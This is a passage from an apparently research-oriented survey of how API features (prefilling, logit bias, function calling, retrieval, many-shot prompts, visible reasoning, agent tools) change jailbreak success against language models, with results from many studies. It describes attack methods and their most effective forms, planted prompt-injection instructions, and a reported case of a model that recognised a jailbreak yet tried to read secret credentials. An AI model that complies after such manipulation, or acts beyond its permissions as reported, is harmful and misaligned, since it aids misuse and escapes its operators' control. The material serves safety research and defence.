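Preventing misuse may not be the main reason for these restrictions. OpenAI's guide presents its rule as a matter of compatibility, and customers in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* say the company's reasoning models have never offered log-probabilities. The restrictions also affect honest users. The customer who started that thread had used log-probabilities to judge how confident the model was in its answers. Finlayson and colleagues wanted providers to keep offering them, partly so that outsiders could detect unannounced changes to a model.

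### What withholding the scores achieves

An attacker can estimate a hidden probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting the compliant openings. With $n$ responses and a true probability $p$, the typical relative error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

To get this error down to 10%, the attacker needs about 100 responses if $p$ is 0.5, 4,900 if it is 0.02, and a million if it is 0.0001. A single query with log-probabilities would give the same information, apart from noise. Withholding log-probabilities therefore adds much more protection to a well-trained model, which almost never complies, than to a weak one, which complies fairly often.

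Leaving logit bias in place would undo much of the benefit of removing log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues call removing log-probabilities alone "theoretically insufficient", because a customer can raise a token's bias until the model chooses it and work out the score from the amount needed. Carlini and colleagues needed about ten queries per score with a simple version of this method and fewer than four with a better one. At the time, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover the full scores if a provider also removed logit bias.

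Reasoning makes a search harder whether or not the provider hides anything. If the model writes out reasoning $r$ before its answer, the chance of a compliant opening is an average over everything it might have written:

$$p(t \mid x, s) = \sum_r p(r \mid x, s)\, p(t \mid x, s, r)$$

A log-probability for the answer's first word would describe only one of these cases, and it could be quite different on the next run. Even with full access to the scores, the attacker would have to average over many runs.

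Hiding one model's log-probabilities does not stop an attacker from using another model's scores to search for prompts. Anthropic had never released log-probabilities for the six Claude models in the 2024 tests, yet prompts found on GPT-4 worked almost every time on four of them and failed completely on the other two. Transfer is therefore unreliable, but an attacker can easily test whether it works. OpenAI's restrictions have since stopped attackers from getting scores from its newest reasoning models, but open-weight models still provide them.

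Searches can also work without scores from any model. Best-of-N does, and so does the automated search against a filtered model described in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), even though most changes to a prompt give it no visible signal. But scores may still make a large difference against a stronger defence. The attack with access to the probability of a target answer broke circuit breakers far more often than Best-of-N or the human testers did.

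A provider that hides scores from its customers can still show them to its own testers. If a well-designed search fails even with exact scores, an outsider who has to estimate them by sampling is unlikely to do better with the same method. A failed search without scores is weaker evidence that the safeguard is strong, because the model may have been close to complying and the testers had no way to see it.

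## Prefilled responses and the depth of refusal training

Score-guided searches can spend thousands of queries looking for a prompt that makes a compliant opening likely. An attacker who can prefill simply writes the opening and lets the model carry on from there. If $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ are the $k$ tokens the attacker has written after a request $x$, the model's own part begins with

$$y_{k+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

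Refusal training makes a refusal likely at the first token of a response, but the attacker has already filled in the first $k$ tokens. At position $k+1$, the model is continuing a text in which the assistant seems to have agreed, and such texts rarely turn into refusals. The model also cannot reliably tell who wrote the opening. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) explains that language models keep no memory between requests. A program resends the whole conversation each time, so whoever controls the program can change the text attributed to the model.

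Most people who prefill have harmless reasons. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older customer guide, recommended prefilling to skip introductions, keep a role-play character consistent and get answers in a fixed format. A developer who needs JSON, a format that programs can read, can start the answer with an opening brace, and the model will usually go straight to the data. Safety researchers also prefill, for example to write the first steps of some misbehaviour into a transcript and see whether the model continues it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill, but customers of a hosted model need the provider to allow it.

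### How far into an answer refusal training reaches

How well prefilling works depends on whether refusal training changed only the start of an answer or all of it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training had mostly changed the start in the models they studied, which they call shallow safety alignment. They compared small Llama 2 and Gemma chat models with the base versions from before that training. They used the same 330 harmful instructions that Xiangyu Qi's team had used in 2023 to test fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 graded the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

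The aligned Llama 2 began its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the base models' responses with phrases like these, the base models became nearly as safe as the aligned ones. The most effective phrase reduced the rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text that these phrases aren't followed by instructions. Refusal training can therefore achieve most of its measured effect just by teaching a model to begin its response with such a phrase.

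To see where training had changed the models, the researchers took a harmful answer $h$ to each request and compared the two versions' next-token probabilities at every position $k$:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, h_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose, to simplify, that only two continuations are possible, refusing and complying. If the aligned model gives refusal a 99% chance at the first position and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is about 2.2. If the aligned model gives refusal a 10% chance forty tokens into the harmful answer and the base model gives it 8%, the divergence is about 0.003. The measured divergence was also large over the first few tokens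 and much smaller after that.

The usual training methods give a model little practice at stopping midway. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, developers score only what the model itself writes, and once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever earns a penalty for what would follow a harmful opening. In the extreme case, the probability of a harmful answer is

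$$\pi(h \mid x) = \underbrace{\pi(h_1 \mid x)}_{0} \times \underbrace{\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)}_{1} = 0$$

A model like this would never give the harmful answer in a chat window, but an attacker who supplied the single token $h_1$ would get the rest of the answer every time.

Real models were less extreme. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the start of each harmful answer, the attack success rate against Llama 2 rose from nearly zero to 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens. The base model's rate without prefilling was 68.6%, which is a rough ceiling, so prefilling forty tokens seems to have undone most of the effect of refusal training.

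The same weakness could explain attacks from other access tiers. GCG's search for a compliant opening is an indirect way of prefilling, and resending a request at a high temperature sometimes produces an answer that doesn't start with a refusal. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changes the first few tokens most, and six training updates raised Llama 2's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%.

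### Two remedies

If models lack practice at stopping, developers can give them some. Qi and colleagues built training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after $k$ tokens and turns into a refusal $r$. They mixed these with ordinary requests $x'$ and the model's original answers $y'$ to them, so that it would stay useful, and minimised

$$-\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] - (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

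Half of the time $k$ was zero, which gives a normal refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The weight $\alpha$ on the safety examples was 0.2. Only 256 harmful requests went into this further training of the Llama 2 chat model, but the divergence from the base model grew at later positions and every attack became less successful:

| Attack on Llama 2 | Before recovery training | After |
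|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG, on the 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings, on the 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model stayed about as useful, winning 49.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8%. The improvement against GCG matters for comparing access tiers because the researchers had trained the model on answers that break off partway, not on GCG's prompts. But on one set of requests GCG still succeeded half as often as before, so it probably doesn't work only by producing a compliant opening.

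Recovery training did not stop people from fine-tuning the model on harmful data, although they succeeded less often in several cases. The prefilling test was also fairly easy to pass. The inserted text was always the start of a plain harmful answer and was at most 40 tokens long, while training had covered up to 100. Training against one kind of opening may not protect a model against others. *INSEP* (2026) describes a more demanding setup, with a varied pool of 86 compliant openings for training and separate ones for testing.

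The other remedy protects the early tokens while somebody fine-tunes the model. Qi and colleagues took the push that ordinary fine-tuning gives each token in the customer's examples, and multiplied it at position $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model during fine-tuning and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model makes a token more probable than the original did. How fast it shrinks depends on $\beta_t$, which they set to 2 for tokens two to five, 0.5 for the first token and 0.1 for all later ones. Once a token has become 100 times as probable as in the original, for example, the weight is about 0.0002 with $\beta_t = 2$ but still about 0.77 with $\beta_t = 0.1$. The customer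 can therefore change most of the answer freely but can hardly change how it begins.

After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 88.9% of requests with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.6% with the constraint. For Gemma, the figures were 81.6% and 1.9%. The constraint was weakest against training that makes Llama 2 comply only when a request contains a secret trigger, with a success rate of 10.9%. It had little effect on fine-tuning for legitimate tasks. Scores for summarising conversations and writing database queries dropped by less than two points, though Llama 2's score on school maths problems fell from 41.7% to 37.4%.

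Only the organisation that runs the fine-tuning can impose such a constraint. It suits a fine-tuning API, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train without it. Because the constraint only preserves the refusals the model already has, it gives no extra protection against prefilling.

### Newer tests

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) ran a much larger test at FAR.AI, reported in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They tried 23 types of prefilled opening on 50 open-weight models from six providers. Most of the 179 requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each type had five versions per request, for a total of 115 attempts per request. An attempt succeeded only if two separate grading models both rated the response seriously harmful. The graders were given the request and the model's own text but not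 the prefilled part.

Struppek and colleagues also sent each plain request 115 times without prefilling, to separate the effect of prefilling from the effect of repeated attempts. The distinction matters for a model like DeepSeek-R1, which answered 83% of the requests at least once without prefilling. Most of the other large, recent models refused plain requests far more consistently. With prefilling, the most successful single type of opening worked on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and one version of Qwen3-Next. An attacker who used all 23 types succeeded on nearly 100% of requests for almost every model. The lowest success rate was 75%, for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. Larger models in a family were generally no safer than smaller ones.

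The types differed a great deal. On average over six recent models, success rates were:

| What the opening does | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitates an internal system message | 73.7% |
| Cites invented research on the subject | 67.5% |
| Starts or announces the requested instructions | 67.3% |
| Agrees and names the request | 47.1% |
| Agrees in general terms | 19.6% |

A reasoning model can reconsider while it thinks, but the thinking also gives an attacker another place to prefill. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the thinking of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3 models, the harmful material usually appeared there, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. They counted these cases as successful attacks because the thinking tended to contain well-organised instructions, and whoever runs the model can read it. A tester who graded only the final answers would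 have reported a much lower attack success rate.

gpt-oss behaved differently. With prefilled thinking, all 23 types together succeeded on only 25% of requests for the larger model. With the thinking stage left empty and the final answer prefilled, they succeeded on at least 99%. This had a cost, because gpt-oss reasons badly without its thinking stage. On a set of maths problems that it normally gets 96.2% right, almost every type of opening lowered its score, by 10 to 54 points. An opening written to resemble gpt-oss's own safety check, but with a favourable verdict, got around this. It succeeded on 92.2% of the harmful requests and reduced the maths score by only 4.8 points. A similar tailored opening for Qwen3-Next's reasoning version succeeded on 54.8%, compared with 32.4% for the best general type.

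Struppek and colleagues also compared the prefilled models' answers with those from copies whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. GPT-5.2 rated the prefilled gpt-oss's answers better than the edited version's in 86.9% of pairs, but for the two Qwen3-Next models it rated the edited versions' answers better in 85.8% and 92.2% of pairs. So prefilling can get answers as often as editing the weights does, but worse ones. Nobody checked whether any of the answers were correct, and most of the requests were general questions that need little reasoning.

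Brůna and colleagues tested three models through their providers' APIs, using 100 AdvBench requests and one attempt each. They combined two kinds of opening with invented "reasoning" in favour of complying:

| What the attacker added to the request | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| General opening | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| Opening that names the request | 83% | 56% | 1% |
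| Invented reasoning alone | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning and general opening | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Reasoning and opening that names the request | 97% | 76% | 0% |

The invented reasoning did nothing alone but helped the attack a lot when combined with an opening. Brůna and colleagues suggest this is because the reasoning ended with a complete sentence, which a refusal can still follow naturally. The openings stopped mid-sentence, which leaves the model few ways to continue. DeepSeek V4 Flash graded all of the responses, including its own, but a person who checked 100 of them agreed with it on 92.

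Claude Haiku 4.5's result contrasts sharply with the 2024 tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, in which prefilling succeeded on 100% of requests for every Claude model they tried. Resistance to prefilling has clearly improved, but the table doesn't show why. Anthropic's API doesn't let customers switch off its safety measures, whereas Gemini's filters were off by default, so Haiku's figures may partly reflect protections around the model. The newer test also left out the kinds of prefill that worked best on open-weight models.

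Haiku may also detect the tampering. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers independent games or blockbusters, so that refusal training wouldn't affect the result. They inserted text arguing for the option the model normally rejects. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions as not its own, depending on their position, and never identified its own text as inserted. Haiku 4.5 was among the four models, out of eight, that identified insertions better than chance. Models also often returned to their usual preference without identifying the insertion. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 did not follow the insertion in 48.6% of cases.

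This complicates prefilling as a test of safeguards, since a model could resist a tester's clumsy prefill but comply with a more convincing one. The problem may be smaller than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether models denied writing the prefilled text, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they departed from it.

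### Providers withdraw the feature

Anthropic stopped accepting prefilled (partly written) answers with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Laravel News' *Claude Opus 4.6 adds adaptive thinking, 128K output, compaction API, and more* listed this as a change that could break customers' software, because requests with a prefilled answer now return an error. According to a release note from the software vendor Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), the restriction covers Claude 4.6 and later models, including on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

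Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 mentions the change in a footnote without giving a reason. Preventing misuse is an obvious possible reason. Compatibility may also have been a reason, because Anthropic had told customers in a later version of its guide that prefilling didn't work with Claude's extended thinking mode either. Developers who used prefilling to set the output format can now use structured outputs, a feature made for that purpose.

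Brůna and colleagues report that OpenAI's interfaces ignore a partly written answer and start a new one, and that Google's main interface for Gemini 3 no longer accepts prefilling, although another route still did when they ran their tests. DeepSeek accepts both a prefilled answer and prefilled reasoning. Brůna and colleagues consider removing prefilling a useful but incomplete defence, because a customer can sometimes steer a model into a chosen opening by other means.

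Withdrawing prefilling makes a hosted model safer in practice even if the model doesn't change. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the model would still refuse after a compliant opening. Anthropic kept the feature for its own automated tester, which uses it to draw out information about the model. When grading those conversations, the company discounts much of what the model does after a prefilled opening, because the public can't prefill responses. Customers can still invent complete earlier turns of a conversation, a weaker technique that Anthropic does count. Opus 4.6 resisted it slightly better than Opus 4.5.

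### How much shallow refusal explains

The divergence measurements are weaker evidence for the shallow account than they look. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work which found that aligned and base models also grow more alike over the course of an answer on requests unrelated to safety. Once an answer is well under way, its own words largely determine what comes next, whatever the model's training. The recovery experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the depth of refusal and the attacks then became less successful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a method that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, the method suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, and the models also resisted prefilling better.

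Newer models don't fit the simplest version of this account, though, in which refusal depends only on the first few tokens. Any agreeable opening would then be enough, but general agreement succeeded only 19.6% of the time in tests by Struppek and colleagues. With a general opening, DeepSeek V4 Flash began a harmful answer and then broke it off in 22% of cases, more often than it complied fully. The openings that worked best gave the model a pretext, such as a fake system message. They seem to work partly as ordinary jailbreaks placed inside the answer, and recovery training on plain harmful text may do little to stop them.

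Defences can also reduce the success of prefilling without being designed to deepen refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method designed for attacks through the prompt. Without special training on prefilled answers, it reduced prefilling's average success rate across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. Results varied by model, and three had rates of 5.5% or lower with prefilled openings of 5 to 25 tokens.

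*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces shallow refusal to a model's tendency to stay consistent with the text so far. This tendency concentrates the effect of safety training near the start of an answer and keeps a harmful answer going once it has begun. An attacker who controls the output can therefore insert harmful text later in the answer, past the positions that deeper training has covered. On this account, making refusal deeper is "helpful but incomplete", and developers should train models to recover from harmful text wherever it appears.

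Researchers disagree about whether a model's internal signals still show that a request is harmful after a compliant opening. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the signals just before the answer begins. The probe could tell harmful requests from safe ones at that point, but its accuracy fell to slightly above chance after a compliant opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. It reinserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn in the middle of a harmful answer and found a clear signal of harmfulness there. The signal became easier to read the further the answer had gone.

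Both results can be true if the information is still in the model but doesn't show up at the ordinary words of the answer, where the failing probe was applied. Prefilling would then leave the information intact but stop the model from acting on it. In that case, a developer might only need to make the model check again during the answer, without teaching it anything new about harm.

Unlike deeper training, *ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately concentrates safety at the start of the answer. The model writes an explicit decision about the request before it replies, and training strengthens both the decision and the reply that follows. Overwriting the decision changes the reply, which confirms that the decision controls it. The defence therefore relies on the attacker being unable to write the start of the answer. A provider can enforce that on a hosted model, but nobody can once the weights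 are public.

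## Tools, retrieved documents, long context and visible reasoning

Prefilling gives customers control over part of the model's output. Other API features add to what the model reads or let it write text outside its answer. A customer can describe functions for the model to call, attach documents, supply a long invented conversation, or read the reasoning that comes before an answer. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens, so any of it can influence the answer.

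Developers have done most of their refusal training on ordinary chat, so the same model, with unchanged parameters, can refuse a request in chat but comply when it arrives through a feature that the training covered less well. These features are also spread across access tiers. Chat users can often attach documents and read some of the model's reasoning, but usually only API customers can define functions or add made-up earlier turns to a conversation.

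### Function calling

Function calling lets a model use outside software. A developer describes each function and the values it needs, called arguments. The model replies with a structured call, such as the name of a weather service and a city. The developer's program runs the call and returns the result to the model. Descriptions and arguments can both be free text, so a developer can put a harmful request in a description and read the model's answer in an argument.

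Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, tested this on six models with 50 requests from AdvBench. They invented a function whose argument called for the harmful text, and used an API setting that forces the model to make the call. They tried up to five versions per request, with GPT-4 as the grader. The attack succeeded on 86% of requests for Gemini 1.5 Pro and on 98% to 100% for the other five models. Further tests helped to separate the causes:

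| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced function call | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Function call, but the model may decline to make it | 2% | 34% | 32% |
| The same text sent as a chat message | 12% | 0% | 4% |
| Forced call, with a safety warning in the function description | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For GPT-4o, forcing the call seems to explain nearly all of the attack's advantage over chat, since the attack did no better than chat when the model could decline the call. Claude and Gemini were more compliant than in chat even when the function was optional, which suggests that their refusal training covered function calls less well. Forcing a call resembles prefilling because the customer decides how the output begins. The model can still write a refusal inside the function's argument, and the safety warning was an instruction to do so.

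The warning scored perfectly, but Wu and colleagues tested it against only one attack, which didn't adapt to it. Because a malicious customer would write the function description, the warning helps against misuse only if the provider adds it where the customer can't remove it. Providers could instead stop customers from forcing function calls, but that would make it harder for honest developers to build reliable applications. Gemini's safety filter blocked some of the chat attacks but didn't act on function arguments.

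In part of *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) studied attacks on developers whose applications use the model. They built a GPT-4 assistant for a fictional food delivery service and played a hostile customer. The assistant disclosed the full specification of its functions and called them with whatever values the customer supplied. It also proposed and attempted a database attack on one of those functions. These case studies did not include success rates, but they show that developers should secure any function the model can call as carefully as one they expose directly to the public.

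### Retrieved documents

Retrieval lets a model answer questions from documents it has not seen in training. In the OpenAI service that Pelrine and colleagues tested, the software split an uploaded file into pieces, searched for those relevant to the question and gave them to the model. The model reads these pieces and its instructions as one continuous text, so it can treat a sentence in a file as a command.

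If the user wrote that sentence to get help that the model would normally refuse, the attack tests the refusal training. If a third party planted it, the attack is prompt injection, which most of the defences tested by Nasr and colleagues were meant to prevent. The planted instruction may ask for something that looks harmless, such as a summary with a negative slant, and refusal training gives the model no reason to decline it.

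Pelrine and colleagues showed that third parties could manipulate GPT-4 by planting instructions in files it searched. After the researchers added an instruction to a copy of a Wikipedia article about Hillary Clinton, the assistant summarised the article negatively. Another planted instruction made the assistant call a function that transferred money. The instruction could be anywhere in the file, but it worked only when the search retrieved the part containing it. A dishonest developer could also mislead users by putting the bias in the system prompt instead of the file.

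Retrieval was less useful to a malicious user. The researchers tried to jailbreak GPT-4 through retrieved text and function results, in case the model gave these more authority than the user's own messages, but the attack failed. They recommended repeating it on later models, because training a model to use retrieval and function calls could create this weakness.

The success rate of planted instructions therefore shouldn't be read as a measure of safeguards against misuse, although one defence may help with both. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeKeep, which adds a separate safety judgement before the model can use its tools. Averaged over four models, SafeKeep reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 25.6% to 2.5% and raised refusals of directly harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. These are benchmark results, and the adaptive attacks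 by Nasr and colleagues are a reason not to assume the 2.5% would hold against an attacker who knew how SafeKeep worked.

### Long context

During 2023, the amount of text that leading models could process at once grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could use the extra room by filling the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then putting the real request at the end. The attack failed on Claude 2.0 with five invented exchanges but worked consistently with 256. The standard version needs API access, because the ChatGPT and Claude apps don't let users insert an invented history.

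Models normally use examples in a prompt to learn what kind of answer is wanted, an ability called in-context learning. The attack appears to use the same ability. Anil and colleagues measured the probability of harmful answers after $n$ examples and found that it followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

$C$ sets how unlikely a harmful answer is at the start, $\alpha$ is how quickly the examples wear down that resistance, and $K$ is a limit that remains however many examples the attacker adds. Take an invented case with a single request and $K = 0$:

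| Examples in the prompt | $C = 10$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | $C = 20$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | $C = 10$, $\alpha = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | nearly 0% | 0.005% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 64 | 29% | 8% | 3% |
| 256 | 54% | 29% | 8% |
| 1,024 | 73% | 54% | 17% |

Doubling $C$ makes the model look far safer with one example, but the attacker can cancel the improvement by using four times as many examples. In general, with $K = 0$, raising $C$ to $C'$ multiplies the number of examples needed by $(C'/C)^{1/\alpha}$. Halving $\alpha$ has a much larger effect, raising the number of examples needed to reach 54% from 256 to 65,536.

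Anil and colleagues found that standard safety training, both supervised and reinforcement learning, made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained no examples but didn't reduce $\alpha$. Training the model specifically to resist many-shot prompts also failed to stop the attack once the prompt was long enough. All of this training would have looked successful in a test that used only short prompts.

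The power law also appeared on tasks unrelated to safety, and larger versions of Claude 2.0 learned faster from examples. The attack relies on this ability to learn from examples, so weakening the ability might also make the model worse at ordinary work. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated the power law on a small Llama 3.1 model.

A newer defence changes the prompt rather than the model. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) treats the harmful examples as a kind of temporary fine-tuning that moves the model's internal state away from refusal. The defence appends one fixed example of safe behaviour to the prompt to move that state back towards refusal. This substantially reduced attack success on open-weight and hosted models, with little loss of usefulness. Like any safeguard outside the model, it works only where a provider runs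 it. When Anthropic withdrew prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6, it still let API customers invent earlier turns, so the change did not remove the access that many-shot attacks need.

### Visible reasoning

Some providers show customers the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. An attacker can learn from this reasoning why the model refused, which a refusal alone usually doesn't reveal, and can use it as a sample of the model's safety reasoning to imitate. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed an attack of this general kind called H-CoT, which *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) cites. H-CoT hijacks the model's reasoning about safety, and its targets included OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

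Hiding the trace would not stop every attack on reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that padding a harmful request with long, harmless reasoning had high success rates on open and proprietary models. The padding drew the model's attention away from the harmful words and weakened its internal refusal signals.

Explicit reasoning about safety can also improve refusals, according to work by Guan and colleagues cited in *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026). Cisco's multi-turn attacks were also much less successful against Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on. But recognising a danger doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid it. Cartagena and Teixeira examined 254 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a forbidden tool call. A rough keyword classifier found that the model's reasoning had acknowledged the risk in 222 of them. In another run, the model identified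 a jailbreak and resolved not to go along with it, then tried to read four secret credentials anyway. Its stated reason was that the system's access controls would stop anything improper.

The safety benefit comes from the reasoning itself, whether or not customers can see it. A provider can therefore hide the trace, which deprives attackers of feedback, and still keep most of that benefit. But hiding the trace makes outside testing harder. Cartagena and Teixeira could check for this kind of failure in only two of their six models, because the others didn't expose their reasoning. Showing the trace also creates another output to protect, since Struppek and colleagues found harmful instructions in the reasoning of models that refused in their final answers.

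### The same requests in chat and with tools

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, often over many steps. Its input combines function descriptions, outside text and a growing history of its own actions. Researchers have tested how this affects refusals by giving models the same harmful requests in chat and as agents.

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, wrote 100 harmful tasks for a web browser and matched each to a chat request. For example, where the chat request was to draft a malicious email, the browser task was to write and send it. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent, with no jailbreak in either case. After people reworded the tasks it had refused, the agent's total rose to 98%.

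The increase was much smaller for some of the other models. As browser agents, Claude 3 Opus attempted 11% of the plain tasks and Llama 3.1 405B attempted 10%. The reasoning model o1-preview attempted 13%, far less than GPT-4o but slightly more than Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, which don't reason before answering. Input length didn't explain the results either. When Kumar and colleagues put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat requests, only Gemini 1.5 Pro became more compliant among the eight models.

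Other early tests found similar gaps. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Chiang and colleagues found that a web agent did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, while its underlying model refused all of them. *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, reports that jailbroken agents remained competent. When it didn't refuse, a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks, almost the same as its 82% on harmless ones. An attacker can therefore get useful help when an agent fails to refuse.

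A browser agent differs from a chatbot in many ways at once. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, changed them one at a time. They gave eight open-weight models the harmful requests from *AgentHarm* under several conditions. In one, the model could see the tools but had instructions to answer in ordinary prose. In another, it had instructions to use them. Refusal rates were:

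| Model | Chat | Tools visible, prose answer | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

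Every model refused less often when it could see the tools, even though it was told not to use them. This accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop in refusals. Telling a model that it was an agent, without showing it any tools, had little consistent effect. A language model graded the chat answers while a program checked for the relevant tool calls, so part of the gap between chat and tool use could come from the grading. The researchers turned off the models' thinking modes where they could.

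Pan and colleagues trace much of the problem to the format developers use for tool descriptions. On another set of requests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% in chat and 3% as an agent. They measured how well the model's internal refusal signal separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.927 in chat to 0.740 with tool descriptions in the usual structured code format. Rewriting the same descriptions as plain text raised it to 0.885, while keeping the format but replacing the words with nonsense raised it only to 0.776. Training on tool use may have taught models to associate the structured format with taking action. SafeKeep uses this finding by showing the model plain-text descriptions while it judges a request, and the structured versions only when it acts.

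Rodríguez and colleagues emphasize what happens after the model has detected the harm. A signal learned from chat still identified harmful requests fairly well when tools were present, but the request had to register as more harmful before the model refused. The two explanations are compatible, since the tool format could both weaken the signal and raise the threshold for refusal. A third experiment suggests that the signal is only part of the explanation. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, restored the refusal signal to its chat level in five models. For most of them, this prevented only a minority of unsafe tool calls, usually by stopping the model from calling any tool.

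The refusals that remained with tools were also easier to break. Rodríguez and colleagues ran the gradient search GCG on requests that a model refused both in chat and with tools, using the same small budget in each setting. Within 40 steps, GCG broke every tool-based refusal they tested on Llama 3.1 70B and none of the chat refusals. On Qwen3 8B it broke 92% with tools and 25% in chat, and on Gemma 4 12B it broke 20% and 0%. An attacker with the same access to the weights can therefore get quite different results depending on whether the model has to refuse in chat or while using tools.

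### What a chat-only test misses

Refusing in chat doesn't mean that a model will refuse to act. Gupta and colleagues measured this directly, using matched requests about finance, healthcare, education and law:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

This share was 52% for Qwen3 14B, 29% for Mistral 7B, 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, 13% for Gemma 3 27B and 10% for Command R7B. The requests in the versions with tools named specific tools, so the wording was not identical across versions. Safety instructions in the system prompt reduced the share for all five models, but for Qwen it fell only from 63% to 39%.

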